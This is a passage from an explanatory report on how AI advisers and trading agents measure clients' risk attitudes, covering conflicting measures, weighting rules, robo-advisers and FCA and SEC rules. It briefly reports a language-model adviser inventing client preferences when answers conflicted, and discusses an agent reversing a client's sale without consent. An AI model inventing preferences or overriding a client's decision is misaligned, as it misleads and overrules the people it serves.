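The test was easy for the models, however, because every scripted reply was clear. No client chose the third option, that she was uncertain, though this may be the honest answer for many people whose ratings change. Real clients may also defend their latest answer, or invent a reason for a change that happened by chance. The question also requires a previous answer, which a new client doesn't have.

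Some evidence suggests that people benefit from reconsidering their answers. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed participants where their hypothetical choices contradicted one another and let them revise those choices. Most revisions made the choices more consistent. But the revised choices may not reflect participants' true preferences, since participants may have chosen what they thought the researchers wanted.

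The researchers also supplied the question, which a chatbot may not ask on its own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models often recognise when a request is ambiguous but rarely ask for clarification, and that they ask even less when they have retrieved documents. A firm that wants its adviser to query a changed answer should therefore set up the service to ask whenever the new answer differs from the one on file.

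## What should an agent do when a client's risk measures conflict?

Lena's rating of 5 puts her about one standard deviation above the average willingness to take risk, and her seven safe choices put her about one below it. An agent with both scores could follow the self-report, follow the lottery choices, weight each by its reliability, use the more cautious score, or ask her about the difference.

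To compare these rules, suppose the firm holds 54% in stocks for the average client and adds or subtracts 23 percentage points for each standard deviation from the average. These numbers give the 77% and 31% in Lena's earlier example.

| Rule | Lena's score | Stocks out of €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the self-report | +1 | €77,000 |
| Follow the lottery choices | −1 | €31,000 |
| Weight both by reliability | +0.45 | about €64,000 |
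| Take the more cautious score | −1 | €31,000 |
| Ask the client | depends on her reply | depends on her reply |

### Following one measure

An agent can rely on the client's self-report because it is steadier than a lottery measure and better at predicting how people invest. The main problem is that the agent then takes one noisy answer at face value, including whatever the client's mood or a recent market rise added to it. The agent also ignores Lena's cautious choices without finding out why she made them.

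*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence for following choices. In the study, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

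Much of the gap came from people's difficulty putting their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices. The better method also varied from person to person, with choices working better for about half of the participants, instructions for a quarter, and the two working equally well for the rest.

However, the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which gave the earlier choices an advantage as predictors. The experiment also tested only how well each signal predicts more lottery choices. The main problem with the lottery rule is that Lena's adviser needs to know how she feels about her savings, and lottery measures have mostly been poor at predicting what people do with theirs.

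A firm could also give a language model both signals and let it decide. But Ellis and Huang found that when the signals conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions. The firm would then be relying on a rule for conflicts that it hadn't chosen and that could change with the model.

### Weighting both scores

A statistician's first thought might be to combine the scores and give the more reliable one more weight. Suppose both measure a single attitude, their errors are independent, and their reliabilities are 0.6 for the self-report and 0.25 for the lottery choices. The best weight for each standardised score is then

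weight = √(own reliability) × (1 − other reliability) / (1 − product of the reliabilities)

The weight is √0.6 × 0.75 / 0.85, or 0.684, for the self-report and √0.25 × 0.4 / 0.85, or 0.235, for the lottery choices. Lena's estimated attitude is therefore 0.684 × 1 + 0.235 × (−1), or about +0.45 standard deviations. The weights add up to less than 1 because the formula also shrinks noisy scores towards the average.

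If the assumptions hold, no other weighted sum of the two scores is more accurate on average. Even then, adding the lottery to the self-report reduces the typical error only from 0.63 to 0.59 standard deviations.

The assumptions don't hold, though. With these reliabilities, two measures of a single attitude should correlate at about 0.39, but in studies the correlation is about 0.1. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of clients would have scores at least as far apart as Lena's with a correlation of 0.39, and about 14% would with a correlation of 0.1.

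If the self-report and the lottery choices instead measure two different attitudes, which correlate at 0.26 once noise is removed, the best weights depend on which attitude the firm wants to estimate.

| What the firm wants to estimate | Weight on self-report | Weight on lottery choices | Lena's estimate | Stock share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single attitude behind both | 0.68 | 0.24 | +0.45 | 64% |
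| The attitude behind the self-report | 0.77 | 0.05 | +0.72 | 70% |
| The attitude behind the lottery choices | 0.15 | 0.48 | −0.33 | 46% |

Reliability shows how noisy each measure is, but not which one the firm should use. To choose, the firm has to decide which attitude should govern a client's savings. If it averages the scores without deciding this, it gives Lena a precise-looking number that may not describe anything about her.

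Even a much higher correlation wouldn't necessarily make the measures interchangeable. Chapman and colleagues show mathematically that two measures can correlate at 0.9 and still have opposite relationships with a third variable, such as income.

### Taking the more cautious score

The cautious rule is appealing because it guards against the more painful mistake. A client with too much in stocks may sell in a panic after a crash and make the loss permanent, while a client with too little can buy more later. The rule is also easy to explain to a regulator.

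But it makes clients in general look more cautious than they are. The lower of two dice averages about 2.5, although each die averages 3.5, and the same thing happens with risk scores. For two standardised scores that follow a bell curve, the average of the lower one is

−√((1 − correlation) / π)

With a correlation of 0.1, this is −√(0.9 / 3.14), or about −0.54. The average client therefore ends up 0.54 standard deviations too low and holds about 12 percentage points less in stocks. If stocks earn 5% a year more than safe assets, a client with €100,000 loses about €600 a year in expected returns.

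The bias grows as the firm adds measures, so a firm that assessed its clients more thoroughly would give them more cautious portfolios for that reason alone. With a third measure that also correlates at 0.1 with the others, the average lowest score is −0.80. Even asking the same self-report question twice and keeping the lower answer produces a bias of 0.32 if the answers correlate at 0.68.

The firm could remove the average bias by comparing each client's lower score with other clients' lower scores. Lena would then be about 0.55 standard deviations below average instead of 1. But her portfolio would still depend on whichever measure happened to come out lower.

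### Why capacity for loss is a ceiling

Taking the lower figure does make sense when one figure is willingness to take risk and the other is capacity for loss. These are separate limits, and a portfolio has to respect both:

stock share = the smaller of the share the client wants and the largest share she can afford

Suppose a client with €100,000 is a bold investor who would like 77% of it in stocks. She needs €90,000 in two years to buy a flat, so she can afford to lose €10,000. If the firm plans for a 40% fall in stocks, she can hold at most €25,000 in them, because 40% of that is €10,000.

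If the firm averaged 77% and 25%, she would hold 51%. A 40% fall would then cost her €20,400 and leave her €10,400 short of the price of the flat. With a ceiling of 25%, she could still buy the flat after the same fall.

The ceiling only works downwards, whereas an average would push up the stock share of every cautious client who happened to be rich.

Errors in measuring capacity can still make the result too cautious on average, since an underestimate lowers the ceiling while an overestimate often changes nothing. But a firm can reduce these errors by checking income, debts and the date of a planned purchase against documents.

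Ross and Lo warn that language models can fail to account for capacity, so a firm that uses one would do better to calculate the ceiling in its own software and apply it to the model's recommendations.

### Asking the client

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) proves that if two clients need different portfolios but an agent has the same information about them, no rule that uses only that information can guarantee the best portfolio for both. This result applies to every rule based on scores alone.

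Suppose a second client, Mara, has the same scores as Lena, +1 and −1. Lena made seven safe choices because she hates the thought of ending up with ten cents, while Mara made hers because she lost track of how the list worked. No formula can tell them apart from these scores alone, so the agent has to find out more, most obviously by asking them.

In the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, one clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted change in advice when a client had picked the wrong answer. The agent would probably need more than one question to resolve the conflict between Lena's risk measures. It could check that she understood the price list, ask what she was thinking of when she chose 5, and then show her what each portfolio would lose in a 40% fall.

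Asking a client which measure she trusts would be less useful. Ellis and Huang let participants choose whether an agent given their choices or one given their instructions would decide for them. The share who picked the better agent was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

The main problem with asking is that Lena may have no settled view. She might stand by both answers, or accept whichever portfolio the agent shows her first. Asking also takes up her time, and the agent can misunderstand her reply.

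### Can a language model conduct the interview?

Takayanagi and colleagues, in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested how well a language model could find out what investors want. Participants read a short description of an invented investor, which implied three investment preferences, and played that person in a chat. The model asked questions until it determined that it had enough information, and the researchers compared the preferences it had recorded with those in the description. A human expert took the model's place in a smaller number of conversations.

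| Invented investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth investor interested in healthcare | 78% correct | 78% correct |
| Conservative investor seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking investor seeking undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

The model did little or no better than guessing, which would have been right about half the time, so it learned almost nothing about the risk-taking investor. Some of the errors started with participants, who confused terms such as "growth" and "value" stocks. When participants were unsure or contradicted themselves, the model sometimes made up a preference. One participant, for example, wanted stocks that don't rise and fall with the economy but also wanted companies that sell non-essential consumer goods, whose stocks usually do.

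These mistakes affected how participants ranked four stocks after discussing them with the model. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's. The average correlation was 0.11 when the model had no information about the investor and 0.48 when it had recorded most of the investor's preferences correctly. When an interview failed to record most preferences correctly, the correlation was −0.23, worse than with no interview, so participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks.

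Participants didn't notice when the adviser had no information about them. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood their needs at 5.76 without that information and 5.72 with it.

The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and far weaker than today's leading models, and the preferences concerned types of company rather than how much to hold in stocks. Current models may well interview clients much better. But a client who can't tell a good interview from a bad one can't be relied on to catch the agent's mistakes, so the agent should repeat back what it has understood and point out contradictions before it recommends anything.

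### Learning from the portfolios a client picks

An agent that manages money for years could also learn from the client's decisions. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robo-adviser that each month either chooses a portfolio itself or asks the client to choose. Each of the client's choices implies a level of risk aversion, and the robo-adviser averages these levels.

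For example, under the Merton rule with the same 5% excess return and 18% volatility as before, a client who picks 60% in stocks has an implied risk aversion of 2.57. If she picks 40% the next time and 50% the time after, the implied values are 3.86 and 3.09. The three values average 3.17, which corresponds to about 49% in stocks.

Asking clients more often gives a better estimate of their risk aversion but takes more of their time. Alsabah and colleagues put the cost of each choice at an hour's pay, or 0.08% of an average account. In their simulations, the robo-adviser asked five times in each of three market conditions and then invested on its own. Within two years, it did nearly as well as an adviser that had known the client's risk aversion from the start.

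That result depends on the assumption that clients' choices are right on average. In the simulations, a single choice could miss the client's true risk aversion by up to 3 in either direction. For a client in the middle of the range, the typical error is about 1.8 for one choice and 0.8 for the average of five. If an app's design makes her pick too much stock every time, averaging her choices won't remove that error, but it will make the agent more confident in its wrong estimate.

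*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models one error of this kind, in which clients overstate their risk aversion after poor returns and understate it after good ones. In one example, a client overstates her risk aversion by 30% after poor returns. If her true value were 3, she would hold 40% in stocks under the Merton rule instead of 51%.

An agent that asks a client about risk very often gets answers that reflect a lot of short-term emotion, while one that rarely asks misses real changes in the client's life. Capponi and colleagues prove that, in an approximation of their model, there is a single best interval between questions, which lies between these extremes. It is longer for clients who react strongly to the market and shorter for those whose circumstances change often.

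With the parameters from their examples, including a 5% chance each month of a personal change that affects the client's attitude to risk, their formula gives a best interval between questions of about four months. At that interval, the agent's estimate of the client's risk tolerance is off by about 12% on average, compared with 18% if it asks every month or only once a year. Nobody knows these parameters for a real client, so the exact interval matters less than the finding that asking too often and asking too rarely both increase the error. Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, already limited clients to one change of risk score a month.

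### Working backwards from choices

Several other systems use inverse optimisation, which takes a client's portfolio and finds the risk aversion that would make it the best one, as the survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains. Ordinary portfolio optimisation finds the best portfolio for a given risk aversion.

*Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) extends the method to risk preferences that change over time. When the researchers applied it to 20 months of portfolios built by a computer program, the estimates were consistent with the risk settings they had given the program. They also applied it to mutual funds. Both are much easier than a household account, where the stock share may reflect an old default or years of not logging in.

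Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) make more allowance for inconsistent clients in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, the client chooses between two portfolios, each described by the chances of different gains and losses. In their sample question, portfolio A could lose up to 13 units and portfolio B up to 10, but B has a higher chance of losing 8 or more. The client's choice suggests whether they worry more about the very worst case or about large losses in general.

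The system starts with a list of possible risk attitudes, gives each the same probability, and updates the probabilities after every answer. Suppose there are only two types of client, cautious and bold, and that cautious clients pick option A 80% of the time and bold clients 30%. If a client picks A, the probability that she is cautious rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. After a second question with the same odds and the same answer, it is 88%. If she occasionally answers wrongly because she is tired or nearly indifferent, the system takes longer to identify her type but still can. A client who misreads every question in the same way would still be misclassified.

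In *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026), the client scores one proposed portfolio at a time and indicates whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. The robo-adviser adjusts its estimate and proposes another portfolio until the score is high enough. This suits people who can't state their risk aversion but can recognize a portfolio they dislike. Wang and Wong prove that the client eventually gets a proposal she accepts, even if her scores contain errors. But the evidence is theoretical, and a real client might accept quite different portfolios depending on which one was proposed first.

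All of these systems could help with Lena's conflict, because they replace small lotteries and abstract ratings with decisions about portfolios. They also need a standard for telling a preference from a mistake. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around that distinction. Ten people bought stocks in a simulation over 30 days, and the researchers inferred from each person's purchases how much they disliked volatility and large falls. The researchers judged language models both on matching each person's purchases and on ranking the stocks by the inferred preferences.

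Models that did well on one test often did badly on the other. Some reproduced people's short-term reactions, while others ranked stocks sensibly but failed to predict what the person would buy. Ten people are too small a sample to draw many conclusions from about investors in general. The benchmark also can't detect every mistake. Because the researchers inferred preferences from purchases, a person's consistent error would count as part of their preferences.

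### Correcting a client or overriding her

An agent that gives less weight to a client's answer may be correcting an error or ignoring what she wants. Bakshi and colleagues argue that willingness to take risk is for the client to state, while her age, income and wealth bear on her capacity for loss. An adviser that uses those facts to revise her stated willingness assumes it can estimate her attitude better than she can report it.

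An adviser can often shrink a client's measured risk tolerance toward the average for people of her age and income. This reduces the average error across clients, and a client who ticked the wrong box gains nothing from having the firm act on her mistake. But a lower average error doesn't show that this particular client was wrong. She may really be more cautious than similar people, and the firm asked her in order to find that out.

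An agent should be much more reluctant to override a concrete statement than a vague one. Lena answered 5 out of 10, and the firm's conversion table turned that into 77% in stocks. If the firm gives her 64% because her answer is noisy, it hasn't overridden anything she said. If she had said she didn't want to lose more than €20,000, 64% would break her limit, because a 40% fall in stocks would cost her €25,600. A client who refuses all financial risk has been just as clear, so moving her into stocks without asking is hard to defend as a correction.

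A firm has reason to think a client made a mistake if she picks a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85, or says that she misread the question. If her answer only differs from what similar people say, the firm has reason to ask her about it. Bakshi and colleagues favour remedies that make advice steadier by gathering more information from the client.

Fear in a falling market is a harder case, since the client may mean what she says and still regret it later. Capponi and colleagues simulated ten years of investing with 60% in stocks in normal times and three different shares in recessions:

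| Stock share in recessions | Average return per year |
|---|---|
| 42%, as a frightened client might want | 5.3% |
| 60%, unchanged | 6.1% |
| 78%, against the client's wishes | 6.8% |

They recommend encouraging clients to keep their share of stocks unchanged, as a middle ground between lowering it when clients are afraid and raising it. Their simulation assumes that stocks return more in recessions than in periods of growth (13.7% a year against 8.1%) and that clients stay invested throughout. But a client might lose patience with an agent that had bought more stocks during a crash, and close her account at the worst moment.

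An agent could avoid some of this conflict by agreeing on a plan with Lena while markets are calm, including what it should do if she later asks to sell. During a crash, it could remind her of the plan and show her what selling might cost. If she still wants to sell, the agent has no error left to correct and should follow her decision.

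## What changes when the agent trades without asking each time?

If Lena moves from a chatbot to an autonomous trading agent, the agent keeps trading on whatever it assumes about her attitude to risk. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, describes how the person's role changes. The person decides when AI only recommends, is an approver when it prepares trades for them to authorise, and is an observer when it acts continuously within agreed limits. As an observer, Lena has to express her attitude to risk in those limits beforehand.

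### Agents that clients can already use

In March 2026, the American broker Public began rolling out agents that watch markets, move money and trade (Public, 2026). Clients describe a task in plain language. According to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, the agent does exactly what the client defined, makes no decisions of its own, and stops when told to.

In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. In September, it added agents to its app that all of its roughly 29 million customers can use without technical skill. A customer can ask for a single trade or set up a "Loop", which might check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts with the earlier, more technical version, and that eToro and Coinbase also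 let customers connect agents.

Robinhood's agents trade in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. Customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time, require it to ask before each trade, and disconnect it. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. At first, agents could trade only shares and couldn't bet on prices falling, but Robinhood planned to add options and cryptocurrency.

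These controls limit the money at stake, but they don't check whether the portfolio fits the client. An agent that can spend at most €1,000 per trade can still buy €77,000 of stocks in 77 trades. Giving the agent a separate account can hide how much risk the client is taking overall. Suppose Lena puts €20,000 of her €100,000 savings into such an account, and the agent keeps 77% of it in stocks. Stocks make up about 15% of her savings if the other €80,000 is in cash, but about 95% if that money is all in stock funds.

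### From a risk class to an instruction

A robo-adviser can assign a model portfolio directly from a client's risk class. An agent that picks its own investments needs more precise instructions, because a portfolio with 77% in stocks could have all of that in a global index fund or in a single company.

One way to start is with a target volatility. If the firm treats bonds and cash as safe, the calculation is

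target volatility = stock share × volatility of stocks

With the 18% volatility used for the Merton rule, a stock share of 77% gives a volatility target of 13.9%. In a one-in-twenty bad year, stocks lose about 24.6% on the earlier assumptions, so Lena would lose 0.77 × 24.6%, or about 19% of her savings.

| For savings of €100,000 | Cautious class | Middle class | Bold class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock share | 31% | 54% | 77% |
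| Target volatility | 5.6% | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| Loss in a one-in-twenty bad year | €7,600 | €13,300 | €19,000 |
| Loss if stocks fall by 40% | €12,400 | €21,600 | €30,800 |

The agent also needs a rule for leverage, meaning investing with borrowed money. If the volatility of stocks drops to 12% in a calm market, an agent with a volatility target of 13.9% would have to borrow more than €15,000 to hold about 116% of the account in stocks. A rule against borrowing caps stocks at 100%, and a firm could set a lower ceiling. A position limit, such as 5% of the account in any one company, prevents the agent from filling its stock allocation with a few risky companies.

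A volatility target and a fixed stock share lead to opposite trades in a crash. Suppose Lena is in the bold class, stocks fall by 40%, and their volatility doubles to 36%. She has €69,200 left, of which €46,200 is in stocks. An agent that restores her 77% share buys about €7,100 of stocks, while one that restores her target volatility sells about €19,600. The firm has to decide which of these rules it means by "bold" and explain the choice to Lena. If many agents had volatility targets, they would also tend to sell together. Mills warns that widespread reliance on similar models and data could produce this kind of herding.

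With a loss limit, the agent stops trading after the account has fallen by a set amount. On the same assumptions, and ignoring interest, the bold portfolio loses more than 10% in about one year in six, and the cautious one in about one year in fifty. A 10% limit would therefore interrupt a bold client's investments fairly often. Selling everything at that point may turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss, so it makes more sense for the agent to pause and contact the client. Prices can also jump past the limit before the agent reacts.

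If Lena is a cautious investor but the firm puts her in the bold class, her volatility and losses will be about two and a half times what they should be. The firm won't detect the mistake from the agent's limits, because it calculated all of them from the same class, and 13% volatility is within the limits for a bold client. To catch the error, the firm needs a limit from another source, such as her capacity for loss or an amount in euros she names herself. If Lena had said she could accept losing €10,000 in a one-in-twenty bad year, the firm would see that the bold portfolio could cost her €19,000.

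Even the typical error in a single rating shifts language models' recommendations by about 8 to 12 percentage points, which would change Lena's loss in a bad year by €2,000 to €3,000.

### Trading on noise

An agent that reconsiders the client's risk level too often can trade just because the model's answers vary randomly. Bakshi and colleagues found that sending a language model the same client description twice changed the recommended stock share by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. Suppose an agent asks such a model for Lena's stock share on each of 250 trading days and trades to match the reply. It would buy or sell €600 to €4,200 on an average day, or €150,000 to about €1 million over the year, even if nothing about Lena or the market had changed. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, she would pay roughly €150 to €1,050.

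The firm can avoid this by storing Lena's stock allocation outside the model and changing it only when her circumstances or wishes change. The model can still choose investments and carry out trades within that allocation.

### When the agent learns from its own trades

TBPN Digest's *Public.com launches AI agents that monitor markets and execute trades automatically* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Public's Jannick Malling, describes six years of portfolio data as a way to tailor agents to the gap between customers' stated and actual risk tolerance. The older data predates the agents, but once an agent trades, the account reflects its decisions as well as the client's. Defaults and inaction already make account data hard to interpret, and the agent's trades make it harder.

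Suppose an agent classes Lena as cautious, with a risk aversion of 5, although her true value is 2. It puts 31% of her savings in stocks. Each month it uses the Merton rule to infer her risk aversion from the share of stocks in the account, and gets 5. After a year, Lena chooses a portfolio with 77% in stocks, which implies a value of 2.

| What the agent averages | Estimated risk aversion | Stock share |
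|---|---|---|
| The first estimate, 12 monthly readings of the account, and Lena's choice | 4.8 | 32% |
| The first estimate and Lena's choice | 3.5 | 44% |

The monthly readings contain no new information about Lena, because the agent itself put the stocks in her portfolio. Counting those readings increases the agent's confidence in its first error and leaves almost no weight on the only decision she has made. To prevent this, the firm can record who initiated each trade and learn only from the client's own decisions.

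Approvals are harder to classify. If Lena approves a portfolio with 31% in stocks, she may like it, or she may have tapped "confirm" without reading. The agent learns even less if she says nothing. It would learn more from her approval if she had picked that portfolio from several, especially if it varied which one it showed first.

The agent's choices also determine which of Lena's reactions it can observe. With 31% of her portfolio in stocks, she loses 12.4% in a 40% crash. If she stays calm, the agent learns that she can tolerate a loss of that size, but not how she would react to the 30.8% loss in the bold portfolio. If the agent raised her stock share every time she stayed calm, it would discover her limit only after she had lost more than she could tolerate.

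### When the client orders a sale in a crash

Even a sale that Lena orders herself could mislead the agent. Suppose she is in the bold class, but the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that she is really cautious. Stocks crash, and she tells it to sell. How much the agent should learn from this depends on how many clients who really are bold would do the same.

If 40% of wrongly classed clients order a sale in a crash, but only 10% of correctly classed ones do, Lena's order to sell raises the chance that she is in the wrong class from 30% to 63%. If fear leads 30% of correctly classed clients to sell too, the chance rises only to 36%. These percentages are invented, but widespread fear is realistic, since even investors who had lost nothing became more risk averse in the study by Guiso and colleagues.

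The agent should carry out a sale Lena has confirmed, but it doesn't have to change her risk class the same day. A sale in a calm market, or a request to keep less in stocks months after prices have recovered, would be much better evidence of a lasting change in her attitude to risk.

If the agent returns to 77% stocks as soon as markets calm down after the sale, it reverses Lena's decision without her consent. If it treats the lower share as permanent, a decision she made one frightened afternoon could keep her stock holdings low for years. It could instead ask her, when she sells, how long the new share should apply, and agree on a date to discuss it again. Until then, it should neither buy the stocks back nor treat the lower share as evidence of her risk tolerance.

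### The model's own answers to a risk questionnaire

Many instructions to an agent don't mention risk. A client who tells an agent to look for opportunities overnight leaves the model to decide how much risk to take, so the model's own tendencies can affect the portfolio.

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, examined these tendencies with a seven-question questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to answer as an individual investor, and gave each model the questionnaire 100 times. Two questions were about the time horizon, and the other five produced a risk score. The researchers then varied the description of the investor.

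| Average risk score when the model answered as | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| A risk-averse person | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| A risk-seeking person | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| A person with below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| A person with above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

With no further description, GPT-4o scored as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two as moderate ones. Gemini gave almost the same answers every time, while GPT-4o varied the most. The models differed by only 5 points, compared with 24 to 30 points between a risk-averse and a risk-seeking persona. A clear statement of the client's attitude to risk should therefore outweigh most of the model's default.

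Wealth alone changed the scores by 16 to 24 points, although no one had told the models that richer people wanted more risk. An agent that assumed this about its clients would confuse capacity for loss with willingness to take risk. The questionnaire may exaggerate the effect, because its risk score also counts investment knowledge and past holdings, and the models may have attributed more of both to wealthier people.

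All three models are much older than those Robinhood offers, so their scores are out of date. A questionnaire also can't show how a model trades. People's descriptions of themselves correlate only weakly with their lottery choices, and a model's answers may match its trades no better. A firm has to look at what its agent buys when the instructions don't specify a level of risk.

### What British regulators expect

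The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Companies must work out which of these activities need its authorisation. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that a business can't avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need authorisation. A product may also need authorisation later as it takes on more tasks.

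Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, gives a fuller account of what regulated firms must do:

- They and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if another company supplies the AI.
- They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and how to control those risks in real time and under stress.
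- They must follow the Consumer Duty, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers' financial objectives.
- They should prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them, by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help.

A firm that lets an agent trade on one noisy answer about a client's attitude to risk would find it hard to argue that a badly fitting portfolio was unforeseeable. However, none of these points is a method for measuring that attitude.

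The FCA had already issued a joint statement with the competition, data protection and communications regulators on 30 October, through their shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will coordinate as more people use them. On 16 November, DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of companies that bring such agents to market.

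Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), responded that consumer protection law applies to Muse as to any other product, so Meta must communicate clearly with customers and offer fair terms. These duties protect users of general-purpose agents, but they don't require anyone to ask how much investment risk a user wants.

### Who has to check that the portfolio suits the client?

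The suitability duty applies to advice and to portfolio management. MiFID II defines portfolio management as managing a client's investments at the firm's discretion under the client's mandate. Who owes the duty therefore depends on who provides the agent and how much it decides.

| Arrangement | Who has to assess suitability |
|---|---|
| A firm's agent chooses Lena's investments under a mandate | The firm, as portfolio manager |
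| A firm's agent recommends trades to Lena personally, and she approves them | The firm, as adviser |
| An agent carries out exact orders, such as buying €200 of one fund every Monday | Probably nobody |
| Lena connects her own agent to an execution-only account | Not the broker, and the agent's provider only if its service counts as advice or portfolio management |

The last arrangement leaves the biggest gap. The broker carries out the order without asking about Lena's attitude to losses. If the product is complex, the broker tests her knowledge, even though the agent chose it. If she built the agent from a general-purpose model, the model's provider may never have agreed to manage anyone's money. Her agent could then hold 77% of her portfolio in stocks when no firm has assessed whether she wants or can afford that risk.

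A company can't escape the duty just by calling its product a tool. If its agent chooses investments for clients at its own discretion, the service looks like portfolio management. Public says its agents make no independent decisions, which matters because carrying out an exact order involves much less discretion than deciding what to buy. A request to "invest this sensibly" leaves nearly every decision to the agent. The law firm Freeths notes in *FCA's Mills Review* that the FCA is considering whether some AI services may come to resemble regulated advice.

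American law is no clearer. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* classes its agent account as self-directed, meaning the customer makes the investment decisions. When Robinhood opened accounts to outside agents in May, it said it did not supervise or audit the agents or guarantee that their output was suitable, and that customers bore all the risk. It also argues that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and compares their suggestions to what a customer might hear from a friend or find online. That argument is harder to make for the agents in its own app, where Robinhood chooses which models to offer. Roberts considers it unclear who would be liable if something went wrong, and Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers have questioned the SEC about investor protection.

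Mills found that about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, while few know that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review also calls for an agent's authority to have clear limits, and for the client to be able to withdraw it and others to verify it. A broker could then check an order from Lena's agent against the limits she had set, and refuse it if it involved borrowing or would take her stock share above her limit. Lena would still have to choose limits that suit her.

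## How can a regulator test whether an agent fits its clients?

A regulator can't examine every client's case as closely as we have examined Lena's. Supervisors have mostly checked advice by reading questionnaires, client files and firms' written procedures. They found many faults that way, but a language-model adviser has no scoring table to read, so a regulator also has to give it client profiles and measure what it recommends.

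### What supervisors found when they looked

Between March 2008 and September 2010, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) found 366 client files that failed its suitability requirements. In 199 of them (54%), the investments didn't match the customer's attitude to risk. Some of the files came from firms the FSA already considered risky, so the figures don't show how common bad advice was across the market.

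The FSA also reviewed 11 risk-profiling tools and found that nine were very likely to give a wrong result in certain circumstances. In some cases, changing any one answer could move a customer into a higher risk category. One firm scored "neither yes or no" as a middling attitude to risk, so a customer who hadn't understood the questions could come out as a medium-risk investor. At another firm, one risk level had no shares and the next had more than half the money in shares. The FSA didn't examine the psychological theory behind the tools.

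Rory Percival, a former FCA specialist, later reviewed six of the most widely used tools. According to Financial Planning Today's *Ex-regulator's risk tool guide highlights limitations*, he found that they had generally improved, with better questions and descriptions that mostly quantified the risk. But a good questionnaire is only part of good advice. The FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* found that about three quarters of customers received good advice, and the regulator had concerns about the advice given to the rest.

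In the United States, the SEC chose to examine robo-advisers with different business models and types of client, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The SEC Declares "You All Fail"* (2021). Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) says that almost all of them received a letter listing deficiencies. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) reports that some firms based their advice on "just a few data points", and NAPA adds that many didn't check periodically whether accounts still met clients' needs.

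In July 2026, the FCA published a review of how firms monitor what happens to their customers, based on a survey of 56 firms (Chmiel, *FCA Points to Account Closures and Affiliate Cuts*, 2026). Some firms hadn't clearly defined good and poor outcomes or explained their thresholds, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026). If a firm doesn't define a poor outcome before it sees its results, it can always judge them acceptable.

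### Checking the questionnaire

An audit should start with the client's answers, because an agent can't give dependable advice if the client's score is unreliable. The auditor asks a random sample of clients to answer the same questions again after a few weeks. By then most will have forgotten their exact answers, but few will have had a major life change.

If 300 clients retake the questionnaire and the correlation between their two scores is 0.60, the 95% interval is about 0.52 to 0.67, which is precise enough to be useful. With 50 clients, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.75, too wide for the auditor to tell a poor questionnaire from a good one. Clients who agree to a retest may also be more careful than the rest, which would make the questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

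Consistent answers can still measure the wrong thing, so the auditor should also check whether the scores predict relevant behavior, such as which clients sell after a market fall.

### Changing one fact at a time

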